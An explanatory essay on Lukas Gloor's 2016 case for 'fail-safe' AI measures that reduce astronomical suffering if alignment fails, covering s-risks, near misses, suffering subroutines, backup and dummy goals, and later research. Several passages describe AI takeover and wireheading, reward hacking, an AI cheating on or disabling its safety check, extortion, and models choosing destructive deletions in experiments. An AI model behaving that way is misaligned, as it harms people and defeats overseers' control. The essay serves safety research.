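# Lukas Gloor's case for "fail-safe" AI: avoiding the worst suffering if alignment fails

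## What did Gloor propose, and why?

Suffering-focused AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing suffering on a vast scale. Most work on the dangers of advanced AI aims at alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. People commonly fear that alignment will fail and an AI with other goals will destroy humanity. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) pointed out that such failures could differ enormously in how much suffering they involve. He proposed that some researchers work on "fail-safe" measures, which make an AI cause less suffering if control of it fails. A measure can count as fail-safe even if humanity dies out, as long as the outcome would have been worse without it.

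Lukas Gloor was then at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small organization that studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. FRI released his eight-page paper in June 2016 as report FRI-16-1, and Gloor last updated it in July. In the acknowledgements, he credited "the central idea" to Brian Tomasik, whose 2013 essay on astronomical future suffering FRI also published. The paper's original subtitle was "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", and a later version has the subtitle "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". The abstract and argument did not change, so the revision removed only the suggestion that this work might be FRI's top intervention.

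FRI had few resources to allocate. It started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. FRI took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, after moving to London, because its staff had come to see the old brand as "confusing and grandiose" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

Gloor wrote mainly for people drawn to suffering-focused ethics, moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Most of these views allow that other things matter too. Two months after the AI report, Gloor argued for them in the Foundational Research Institute's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), largely through thought experiments. In one, a traveler with time for a single stop can either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or help a thousand miserable beings on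 an inhabited one. Many people would help the thousand. In another, a person can die painlessly now, or endure a week of the worst possible torture and then enjoy forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Anyone who turns down the forty years seems to think that some suffering is too bad for any amount of pleasure to make up for, at least in their own life.

Someone with these views would worry less about AI causing human extinction than about a powerful AI that spreads through space, has no concern for suffering, and creates suffering minds whenever they are even slightly useful to it.

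Such dangers are now usually called s-risks, short for suffering risks. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They used "astronomical" almost literally, citing estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. Gloor did not use the term s-risk in his 2016 report, where he wrote of "astronomical disvalue" and, once, of "risks of astronomical suffering". The term appeared three months later in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Gloor, who credited Tomasik's 2013 essay with essentially coining the term.

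### The argument from easier targets

Gloor began with how much has to go right before AI leads to a flourishing world that is mostly free of suffering:

1. The right group of people builds the AI that gains a decisive advantage over its competitors.
2. These people know how to program good values into an AI, or how to make an AI learn them.
3. They have a satisfactory description of what those values are, either written out directly or reached through some procedure that extrapolates them.
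4. They may also need to get decision theory right (the theory of how an agent should choose) and to guard against many failures that are hard to anticipate.

Gloor thought that luck might lead to a good outcome in other ways, but that only meeting all four of these requirements was safe. The report gives no probabilities, but if each requirement independently had an even chance of being met, all four would be met one time in sixteen. The list also assumes that a single AI becomes more powerful than every rival, a common view in 2016. A world with several AIs of similar strength would need a different list, which might not be shorter.

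If failure is that likely, it matters what failure looks like. An AI that escapes control might fill space with machinery that feels nothing, or it might run astronomical numbers of suffering minds as workers or simulations. An AI that does exactly what cruel or careless makers wanted could also produce terrible outcomes, as could one whose goals narrowly miss good ones. Gloor's central claim is that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than reaching the best one, because a good future is a single, highly specific target, while there are many ways to avoid the terrible ones.

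Althaus and Gloor later compared creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye in the space of all outcomes. On practical grounds, the report adds that people who want a good future need fine control over an AI's values, whereas people who want to avoid the worst suffering need only enough control to prevent it. The second group can also work on kinds of AI that are otherwise too hard to steer.

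Another part of the same essay exposes a weakness in the bull's-eye picture. Althaus and Gloor argue there that astronomical suffering is fairly likely because many different routes lead to it and any one of them is enough. But the more routes there are, the more of them somebody has to block. A weaker form of the claim still holds, because blocking even one route does some good, while meeting only three of Gloor's four conditions may do none and could even produce one of the near misses he feared most.

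### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that of 100 equally likely futures, 10 go well, 85 fail with little suffering and 5 fail terribly. Say general alignment work raises the number of successes from 10 to 11. If the extra success is equally likely to replace any of the 90 failures, the expected number of terrible futures falls by 5/90, or about 0.056. A fail-safe measure that prevents a tenth of the terrible futures lowers the number by 0.5, nine times as much.

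The factor of nine does not depend on how many of the 90 failures are terrible. Whether there are 5 terrible futures or 20, general work prevents one ninetieth of them and the fail-safe measure prevents one tenth. The fail-safe measure would still do better than general work if it prevented anything more than one ninetieth, or about 1.1%, of the terrible futures.

The bar may be higher than it looks, because the example depends on several assumptions. The most important is that researchers can tell in advance which failures would be terrible and what would prevent them. The example also assumes that the two efforts take the same resources. If the resources used for the fail-safe measure could have produced nine extra successes instead of one, the two would be equally good. Finally, it assumes that the extra success replaces terrible and harmless failures in proportion to how common each kind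 is. Alignment work might mostly rescue near misses, since these are closest to success, and would then prevent more terrible futures than in the example. It might also turn harmless failures into near misses and so add terrible futures, a possibility Gloor took seriously.

The example so far counts only terrible futures, as a strict suffering reducer would. Someone who also cares about good futures gets a different answer. Suppose a good future is worth 1, a mild failure 0 and a terrible future −1, and the fail-safe measure turns terrible futures into mild failures. The extra success from general alignment work is worth about 1.06 and the fail-safe measure 0.5, so general alignment work is worth about twice as much. The fail-safe measure is worth more only when a terrible future is more than 2.25 times as bad as a good one is good.

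### The question that FRI set aside

Before 2016, FRI had focused on the broader question of whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for reducing suffering. The answer is not obvious, because successful AI safety work makes humanity more likely to survive and spread through space, and a future with vastly more minds could contain vastly more suffering as well as happiness. Althaus and Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets whose outcomes are all the possible futures, a few of them utopias and some very bad.

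Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future. It also depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. Both are hard to determine. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists (members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one, which the two of them thought was far too high.

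Gloor concluded that FRI had been asking about too broad a category. AI safety covers many kinds of work, and someone who is unsure whether the whole field reduces suffering may still be able to tell that part of it does. In the invented example, a suffering reducer can be unsure whether the eleventh success is good and still want to prevent the 0.5 terrible futures. Gloor thought FRI should look next at one part of AI safety, fail-safe measures.

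### Would every value system agree?

Gloor also argued that these measures are positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", according to nearly all other value systems. If so, suffering reducers could pursue them without coming into conflict with people who hold other values.

Sotala and Gloor tested something close to this claim in 2017 by asking how each of the main families of moral theory would regard vast suffering. They distinguished three outcomes by size. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers so badly at some point in time that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy lives at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

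Such outcomes are objectionable under rights-based theories to the extent that people or animals have a right to be spared needless suffering. They can also be objectionable indirectly, for example when a mind cannot escape its misery and so lacks any meaningful autonomy. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would put relief for hellish lives ahead of further gains for the well-off.

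Classical utilitarians are a harder case because they add up happiness and subtract suffering, and they may count 10²⁰ miserable lives as exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. They would prefer no suffering at all, but they might accept astronomical numbers of suffering beings if that were the only way to have an even larger number of happy ones. Sotala and Gloor expect the pan-generational outcome to be the only one that classical utilitarians would reject under all circumstances.

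Sotala and Gloor nonetheless conclude that nearly all plausible value systems give reason to avoid s-risks. This is a judgment about theories rather than a survey finding, and they deliberately left out the intuitions that count against giving suffering priority. Their conclusion supports the claim that almost everyone has some reason to want fail-safe measures, but not that almost everyone would pay for them. The utilitarian in the example above, who values good and terrible futures symmetrically, has no objection to the fail-safe measure but would still spend the money on alignment. Sotala and Gloor seem to see the problem, since they recommend looking for work that lowers either the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without raising the other.

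How far the agreement reaches also depends on what counts as an s-risk, and the early definition was too broad. It compared future suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far. A happy civilization spread over many galaxies could exceed that total with a tiny share of its population in distress, or even with occasional headaches if one ignores the word "severe" in the definition. Critics complained that the term lumped hellish futures together with futures that most people would call utopian.

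The institute narrowed the definition, which now covers events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are large compared with the suffering expected in the future. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) has since adopted the same definition. In 2023, Gloor gave two reasons for the change. First, s-risks in general would start to look unimportant if the label covered things that were not a practical priority even for people who put suffering first. Second, calling the utopia with headaches an s-risk suggested that somebody ought to prevent that whole future, which Gloor and colleagues had never meant.

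The new wording answers the complaint but is somewhat less clear. Althaus and Gloor's revised essay still gives the example of an s-risk that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion. Under the revised definition, this event is an s-risk only if 10²⁵ unhappy beings are a lot compared with the suffering to expect anyway, and people's forecasts of that suffering differ widely. Gloor has conceded that the definition would not withstand much scrutiny, but he regards it as a useful pointer.

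### Is the work still neglected?

The claim that s-risks are neglected was easy to accept in 2016, when Althaus and Gloor knew of no organization besides their own that had made them its main focus. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) still argue that AI governance has "largely overlooked" large-scale intense suffering from AI. *The case for suffering focused AI governance*, another 2026 essay, makes much the same complaint. But these are advocates asking for more attention to their subject, so numbers are better evidence.

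The available estimates mostly support them. In *S-risks*, a profile for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on s-risks. *How to make a difference*, also from 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. The two estimates are from different dates, so the twenty-to-one ratio is rough.

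Gloor's old institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has grown since 2014 but is still small. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked donors for $400,000 and planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator in 2026. It had lost an executive director in January 2025 and a research director in August.

Fail-safe measures in Gloor's sense may be more neglected than the topic of suffering. Leighton and Veldran cover a much wider range of issues, from workplace surveillance and factory farming to AI that exploits humans as resources. They ask policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. None of this deals specifically with what an AI should do once control has failed.

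Some work relevant to s-risks is now done under other names. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow examples of bad behavior can become malicious much more generally. Its staff study this because they consider malicious AI personas especially worrying for s-risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published follow-up research, so a count of people who describe their work as s-risk reduction will miss some who work on the same problems.

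## How could a failed AI cause suffering on a vast scale?

Gloor sorted bad outcomes into three types by how much control the makers had over the AI's goals. In Type I, the AI has the goals its makers intended, but those goals are wrong. Type II is the near miss, in which careful makers aim for good goals and get them slightly wrong. In Type III, an uncontrolled AI takes over, though its makers did not intend its goals or did not intend it to take control.

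### Controlled AI with bad goals

Type I can occur without any technical failure. An AI might care only about humans and minds much like theirs, and ignore suffering in simulated animals or in its own programs. Vengeful makers, such as religious fundamentalists who think sinners deserve torment, might use a perfectly obedient AI to inflict it. Or the makers might give every living person a planet or a galaxy and set no rules for what happens there. Sotala and Gloor considered it practically certain that some owners would then be cruel. If even one in a million of the eight billion owners were a sadist, sadists would own 8,000 planets or galaxies.

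A less obvious danger is an AI with the goals of a classical utilitarian and no regard for anyone with other values. It would accept suffering if avoiding it took time and resources that could produce even more happiness. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing workers that cannot suffer took an extra year, the AI would count the delay as about 3 × 10²¹ lives lost, and might well send out suffering workers instead. Gloor thought an AI willing to compromise with people focused on reducing suffering could perhaps prevent most of this suffering while giving up no more than 15% of the happiness.

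### Near misses

A near miss is dangerous because the AI's goal refers to sentient beings. Suppose the developers try to specify happy creatures and good conditions for them, but a programming mistake makes the conditions miserable. An AI maximizing this goal would then fill as much of the universe as it could with miserable creatures. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik describes a version in which the AI saves computation by simulating people in too little detail, and the simulated people go mad. An AI with a random goal would be very unlikely to make this mistake, so Tomasik worries that partial progress on alignment could make near misses more likely.

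An AI could also have a sound goal but reason badly about it because of faulty initial beliefs (priors) or a faulty decision theory. Gloor called such cases "black swans", but he did not describe how any of them would lead to suffering.

Sotala and Gloor, who discussed near misses under Bostrom's term "flawed realization," added that one could occur if an AI learned human values from history and gave too much weight to values that people no longer hold. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. The mistake could also be much simpler. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a flipped sign that makes an AI minimize what it should maximize.

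### Uncontrolled AI

An uncontrolled AI would probably have a goal unrelated to minds, unless its makers modeled it on the brain. Gloor nonetheless thought it could create vast suffering through its workers, its simulations and its wars.

To expand into space, an AI would need huge numbers of robots and programs to build, invent and coordinate, and some of them might suffer. People in this field call such programs "suffering subroutines". A subroutine is a part of a program that does one task. The worry goes back at least to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), an imagined conversation about whether the computations a superintelligence runs to achieve its goals deserve moral concern.

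Human societies also tolerate suffering when it is useful, but some of their members object, as Sotala noted in the Future of Life Institute interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). Factory farming continues, for example, but many people work hard to reform it. If an AI without empathy controlled everything, nobody could do the same for its workers. The AI could also support an enormous number of workers with a tiny share of its resources. At the estimated 10²⁵ minds per star, a millionth of one star's output could support 10¹⁹ minds, more than a billion times the number of people alive today.

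An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn how common aliens are and what they are likely to value. Detailed enough simulations could repeat the suffering of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years. Sotala and Gloor classify this as "mind crime", Bostrom's term for mistreating simulated minds. They also include an AI that creates conscious simulations of humans, studies their psychology and then destroys them.

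According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, simulating a planet atom by atom seems to require a computer larger than the planet. An AI would probably model most of the planet coarsely and simulate in detail only what matters, such as living organisms. Any simulated minds would be in those detailed parts. But ecologists already get useful results from very coarse models of ecosystems, so an AI might learn what it needs without simulating anything that feels.

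Finally, AIs from different parts of the universe might meet and fight over resources, though Gloor thought they might also compromise. He does not explain in his report who would suffer in such a war. The 2017 paper describes a clearer mechanism, extortion, in which an AI creates suffering minds to pressure an opponent that cares about suffering. Extortion differs from the other cases because it depends on the suffering itself. An AI could replace suffering workers with equally good ones that feel nothing, but an opponent would not give in to a threat against minds it knew could not suffer.

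The 2017 paper groups AI-caused suffering into suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realization. These categories are based mostly on where the suffering occurs, so an AI that cares only about humans appears under both subroutines and mind crime. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge in a footnote that this part of the paper reprints material from the 2016 report, so the paper is not independent support for that report.

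### Why a modest goal could be worse

In all of Gloor's Type III scenarios, the suffering comes from the AI's means and not its ends. He concluded from this, using an idea he credited to Carl Shulman, that an uncontrolled AI with a modest goal could be worse than one with a limitless goal.

The standard example of an AI with a limitless goal is the "paperclip maximizer", which turns everything it can into paperclips. Using resources for simulations or planning leaves it fewer to turn into paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has no other use for its resources, so it can put them all into predicting threats and simulating possible enemies. Gloor thought an AI that cares only about its own reward signal would behave much like the protector.

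An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Let x be the share of its resources that an AI spends on such instrumental computation, and let its chance of keeping control be

p(x) = 1 − 0.5e^(−20x)

An AI that puts no resources into security has a 50% chance of keeping control, and each further addition helps less than the one before. The maximizer can turn only the remaining share, 1 − x, into paperclips, and only if it keeps control, so it maximizes (1 − x)p(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives (10.5 − 10x)e^(−20x) = 1, which holds near x = 0.11. At that point the maximizer has about a 95% chance of keeping control, and more security would lower the expected number of paperclips. The protector maximizes p(x) alone, which keeps rising with x, so it goes on to x = 1 and does about nine times as much instrumental computation as the maximizer.

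Most of this computing barely improves the protector's chance of keeping control. Going from x = 0.5 to x = 1 raises that chance by about 0.00002, so even a small drawback to computing would greatly change how much the protector uses. Suppose large numbers of workers sometimes malfunction, and this lowers the protector's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points if it uses all its resources, and by proportionally less if it uses a smaller share. It would then stop near x = 0.46, still about four times the maximizer's share.

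For the same reason, the protector would be easy to bargain with. It could give half its resources to a maximizer in exchange for a promise to leave the paperclip alone, and lose only that 0.00002. Gloor notes in a footnote that protectors may be easier to compromise with, and so may end up doing some maximizing for others. How much this matters depends on whether the protector has a rival worth bargaining with. An AI that has beaten every competitor may not meet one for a very long time.

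The argument also assumes that making paperclips involves little suffering, although factories and their workers are also means to an end. Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives some support for this assumption. Once the factories are running, simple machines could repeat the same steps, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, much as an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs to pay attention. Guarding against unknown enemies is less routine, so the protector's work seems more likely to need minds. If factory work needed suffering minds just as often, the two AIs would be about equally bad.

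### Could an AI's workers suffer?

Most of the Type III danger depends on whether an AI's programs could suffer. Gloor's main argument for this possibility is that evolution has produced many sentient minds. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest ways to build a mind produce one that can suffer.

The word "weakly" seems right. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council that regarded all vertebrates, at least, as capable of feeling pain. But vertebrates share an ancestor, so their tens of thousands of species may show only that pain evolved once and was useful enough to keep. Octopuses, whose brains evolved separately, would be better evidence if they feel pain too. Evolution also has to modify the animals that already exist, whereas an AI could design its workers from scratch.

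In a newer argument, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues observe that many features that theories of consciousness treat as important, such as monitoring one's own thinking and having a model of oneself, would also help a system to be generally intelligent. If so, capable workers might tend to be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a co-author, has raised an objection, which the paper discusses as a serious one, that two kinds of system can solve the same problem in similar ways although only one of them is conscious. Researchers have built their theories mainly by studying humans, who are both intelligent and conscious, so it is hard to tell which features go with intelligence and which with consciousness.

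Estimates for today's AI vary just as widely. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller and colleagues started from a one-in-six chance that the language models of 2024 were conscious, then updated it separately under different views of consciousness. The median probability was 0.02 on a view that stresses similarity to living things and 0.57 on one that stresses cognitive complexity. Chandaria and colleagues got probabilities from below 0.01 to about 0.8 for current language models by varying their assumptions. They warn against reading this as a measured range.

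Suffering requires more than consciousness, since a conscious system might have no states that feel bad. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviewed three recent studies that reported something like emotions, pleasure and pain, or welfare in language models. The researchers found internal states that vary with good and bad situations, but they did not show that these states work as feelings do, for example by driving the model to seek more or less of something. In one of the studies, Anthropic researchers found that a model uses the same internal patterns for its own character's emotions as for those of users and fictional people. This looks more like understanding emotions than having them. Williams concluded that the question is "wide open".

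In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) identified a pattern of activity in each of 25 open language models that distinguishes pain from fear, anger and other controls, though they do not claim that the models suffer. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering that the model observed in a user. When the researchers strengthened the pattern in several models and had them choose between buttons, the models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return, so the researchers think the pattern disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it makes them seek relief.

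A superintelligence's worker programs might be nothing like language models and far simpler. Sotala and Gloor point out that suffering subroutines would be less common if suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model. In Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik considers the opposite possibility that even very simple programs matter slightly, though he is undecided about how much. If they do, good futures could also contain suffering subroutines. A simulated paradise might even contain more of them than galaxies of paperclip factories, because simulating human brains takes more complex programs than running a factory.

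### Would suffering be useful to the AI?

Even if workers could suffer, an AI would need a reason to build them that way. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behavior, and that it might be the simplest way to do so. They add that negative emotions tend to prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find the specific responses useful but have little use for play or exploration, so its workers could have bad experiences and almost no good ones.

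The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that an agent must suffer to motivate itself. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, cite simulations in which agents did better with a mixture of positive and negative states than with positive states alone. But a system can respond to a negative signal without suffering, as a thermostat does when it responds to cold.

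*The Pain Axis* gives a little evidence against pain being useful. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pain pattern, the models became more destructive. They tested the factual knowledge of one model, which answered about as accurately as before (69% against 68.5%). But they switched the pattern on artificially, whereas an animal's pain comes when something is damaging it and can teach it what to avoid.

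Agarwal and Edelman also propose ways to keep the benefits of consciousness without the suffering. One is to train an AI, much as some meditators train themselves, to stop identifying with the self that has the bad experiences. Another is to run it without a conscious self and switch the self on only for hard decisions. They leave open whether either method would work without making the AI less capable. An AI indifferent to suffering would use such designs only if they worked at least as well as designs that suffer and needed no more resources.

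## What are the fail-safe measures, and what could go wrong with each?

Gloor described two kinds of work for people who want AI to cause less suffering. The first is to influence the values that go into a controlled AI, for example by getting people to care about animals and unfamiliar digital minds, encouraging people with different values to cooperate, or funding the safety project with the best values. He did not count this as fail-safe, because it helps only if the AI's makers keep control. FRI and others had also already given it a lot of thought.

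The other kind consists of four fail-safe measures. Researchers could solve the worst problems first, or concentrate on the type of AI that would fail worst. They could also give an AI a backup goal, or use harmless "dummy" goals in early experiments. Gloor called backup and dummy goals "graceful fails", because they reduce the harm from a failure instead of making it less likely.

### Solving the worst problems first

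Partial progress on alignment could turn a harmless failure into a near miss. Gloor proposed that researchers first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that further progress would be unlikely to produce one. He therefore wanted them to compare methods of giving an AI values by how badly each would fail, and to work on the method least likely to end terribly.

Gloor compared writing out an AI's goal explicitly with "indirect normativity", in which the makers specify a procedure for finding the right values and leave the AI to carry it out. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gave two examples of possible goals. Calculating as many digits of π as possible is fairly easy to program but unlikely to be safe. Carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly,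 might turn out well but was far beyond anyone's ability to program.

Someone who wants to reduce suffering could rank these two in the opposite order from someone hoping for utopia, because only a botched version of humanity's values would be a near miss.

Gloor also asked whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. He did not answer these questions in the report. Answering them requires predicting how a method will fail before anyone has built a superintelligence with it, and the most important failures may be ones nobody has thought of.

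### Safety work on the AI that would fail worst

Gloor expected different types of AI to fail in different ways. Since avoiding the worst suffering takes less control than reaching a good future, suffering reducers could work on whichever type is most likely to become superintelligent, or whichever would fail worst. Gloor thought the first choice depended on uncontrolled AI being worse on average than controlled or nearly controlled AI. If nearly controlled AI is worse, a little extra control could do harm.

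His main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. After DeepMind's recent successes, he thought the first superintelligence might well be purely a reinforcement learner. Such a system could "wirehead", or seize control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum. A clever one might wait to do this until it had taken over. Like the paperclip protector, it could then put nearly all its resources into precautions, such as colonizing other galaxies for protection and research. Gloor suggested work on interrupting these systems safely and on teaching them values.

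Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm were less worried about reward seekers. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they noted that the reinforcement learners of the time might never become superintelligent, because an agent that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware. The two views are compatible because Gloor's wireheader is a more advanced system that can plan its own defense. His scenario therefore requires an AI that learns to understand itself and still cares only about its reward.

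Today's leading systems only partly fit the 2016 picture. Most are language models, which developers first train to predict text and then improve with reinforcement learning. The reward shapes the model during training, but the finished model doesn't necessarily pursue reward. Still, models sometimes "reward hack", getting a high score through a trick instead of doing the task properly.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes gathering these impulses into a single desire to score well on the current task, which should be satiable. The protector that Gloor feared is a wireheader that wants its reward to continue, and so has to defend the machinery that supplies it. An AI that wanted only to score well on the current task would have little to defend once the task was over, because the score in Redwood's proposal is not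 a number stored somewhere, and wanting it does not require thinking about long-term power. If training instead produced a desire for high scores on all future tasks, the protector problem would return.

Gloor's other candidate was AI modeled on the human brain, which he thought more likely if scientists first learned to emulate whole brains in software. Its values would probably be humanlike, which would make bad values and near misses possible. He noted that this work might be less urgent, because emulation is less likely to come first if advanced AI arrives early.

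Gloor cautioned that none of this work should speed up AI development, either in general or in the types of AI that are hardest to control. This is difficult to guarantee, because a method that makes a hard-to-control type of AI easier to direct also makes it more useful, which gives companies a reason to build more of it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example of teaching language models with a reward learned from human judgments, describes the approach as important for capability as well as safety. This is much the kind of work Gloor had in mind when he recommended teaching values to reinforcement learners.

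### Backup goals

A backup goal is a second, simpler goal that takes over if the main goal, as implemented, fails certain safety checks. Gloor thought such safety nets would be easiest to introduce among researchers who already worry about near misses. He thought it would be difficult to choose checks that people with different values could accept, and to make sure the AI switches goals when it should.

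How serious the first difficulty is depends partly on how bad a near miss would be. If an AI's main goal has a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being a near miss, the check catches half of the near misses, and the backup goal leads to an empty future worth 0, then someone who thinks a near miss is as bad as a success is good should want the switch only if it fires by mistake in fewer than about 5.6% of successes. For someone who thinks a near miss is ten times as bad, the limit rises to about 56%, and a strict suffering reducer would not mind if the switch fired every time. Every false alarm deprives other people of a future they wanted, so a backup goal is "unobjectionable" only if false alarms are rare.

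If the switch doesn't trigger, the AI behaves as if it had no backup. This could easily happen if the developers write the check under the same misconception that made them get the main goal wrong. A capable AI would also have a motive to cheat on the check or disable it, because switching would mean giving up its main goal.

Bostrom's 2014 paper contains a fallback that needs no switch. In his "Hail Mary" approach, people who cannot specify good values in time make their AI defer to other superintelligences that might exist elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values close to human ones. In one version, the AI wants every large region of space to contain a "cookie", some cheap object such as a particular data file. It cannot make cookies in distant regions itself, so it does favors for the alien AIs that it expects to make them in return, even though the two sides never communicate.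 Bostrom suggested mixing this desire into the main goal. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and as long as U₁ is not negative, the formula is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

Here U₁ measures success at the main goal, U₂ is the share of alien AIs that make the cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies count.

Suppose the main goal goes wrong and the AI wants paperclips, with 10¹¹ galaxies to make them in. If γ is 0.1 and no aliens make cookies yet, persuading 1% of aliens to make them multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI would give up about 10⁸ galaxies to do it. (Bostrom gives 10⁹, which does not follow from the formula.) Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get 1% of the influence. People would then get 100 galaxies, or 1,000 if the AI gave up 10⁹.

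The mixture works only if the mistake in U₁ leaves U₂ intact. It also gives influence to strangers who might not mind suffering at all. *Plan B*, a talk about training language models to fail less severely, mentions Bostrom's idea and then the more modest aim of keeping an AI from having spiteful or sadistic goals.

Gloor's description of a good backup as simple and unambitious is also hard to reconcile with his warning about protectors. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, includes the question of how to request ten paperclips without the AI devoting the universe to slightly improving its chance of success. A good backup goal would therefore have to limit how much the AI does, as well as how much the goal requires. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill's proposal for risk-averse AI, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, raises a similar question, since it would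 make each additional resource worth less to the AI.

Sotala and Gloor suggested in 2017 that a fail-safe AI could instead be tasked with buying time while people work on alignment. They also warned against a backup goal of reducing suffering. If there are several superintelligences, this goal would give the others a reason to create suffering as a means of extortion. A backup goal that ignores suffering avoids this danger, but an AI with such a goal would have no reason to avoid using workers that suffer.

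### Dummy goals

Backup goals are of little use if an AI's makers see no danger and never install one. For such projects, Gloor proposed dummy goals, which researchers would use while building and testing early AI systems. A dummy goal should be easy to program and interesting enough that researchers can set the AI many kinds of problems and track its progress toward general intelligence. It should also lead to a decent outcome in the unlikely event of a "hard takeoff", in which the AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent before anyone can react.

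Gloor named no goal that meets all three conditions. Bostrom's π calculator is easy to program, and it might cause less suffering than most uncontrolled AIs because it has a use for every spare computer. But researchers would learn little about general intelligence from watching it calculate digits. A goal that requires the AI to understand people would be a better test, but it would be worse for a superintelligence to pursue if its makers had specified it slightly wrong.

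Another difficulty is that researchers who think a hard takeoff very unlikely have little reason to adopt a less convenient goal. Gloor hoped they would lose nothing by using one that was easy and interesting. That was more plausible when researchers mostly tested an AI on a single game or puzzle. Developers now train language models on huge collections of text and many different tasks, which no single goal could simply replace.

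### Staying far from fates worse than death

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) called an outcome "hyperexistential" if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposed that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome, a principle he called hyperexistential separation. Sotala and Gloor recommended research on it in 2017, and Gloor listed it among promising directions again in 2023.

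Let V be a complete and correct account of what people value. An AI that maximizes V would be wonderful, but reversing a single sign would make it maximize −V and pursue what people hate most. Even without that error, V is dangerous if the AI is open to extortion, because the most effective threat against the AI is to bring about the worst outcome according to V.

During work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a software bug flipped the sign of a model's reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language. The model kept writing fluently while making its text as negative as it could, which the researchers described as "maximally bad output". The forum post *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* connects the incident to Yudkowsky's principle and quotes OpenAI's account of what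 the model wrote. The instructions had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon produced nothing else.

The incident shows that reversing an AI's goal can leave its abilities intact, and that the result depends on what its makers rate lowest. If they rate something harmless lowest, a reversed AI should be harmless too, or at least no worse than a paperclip maximizer.

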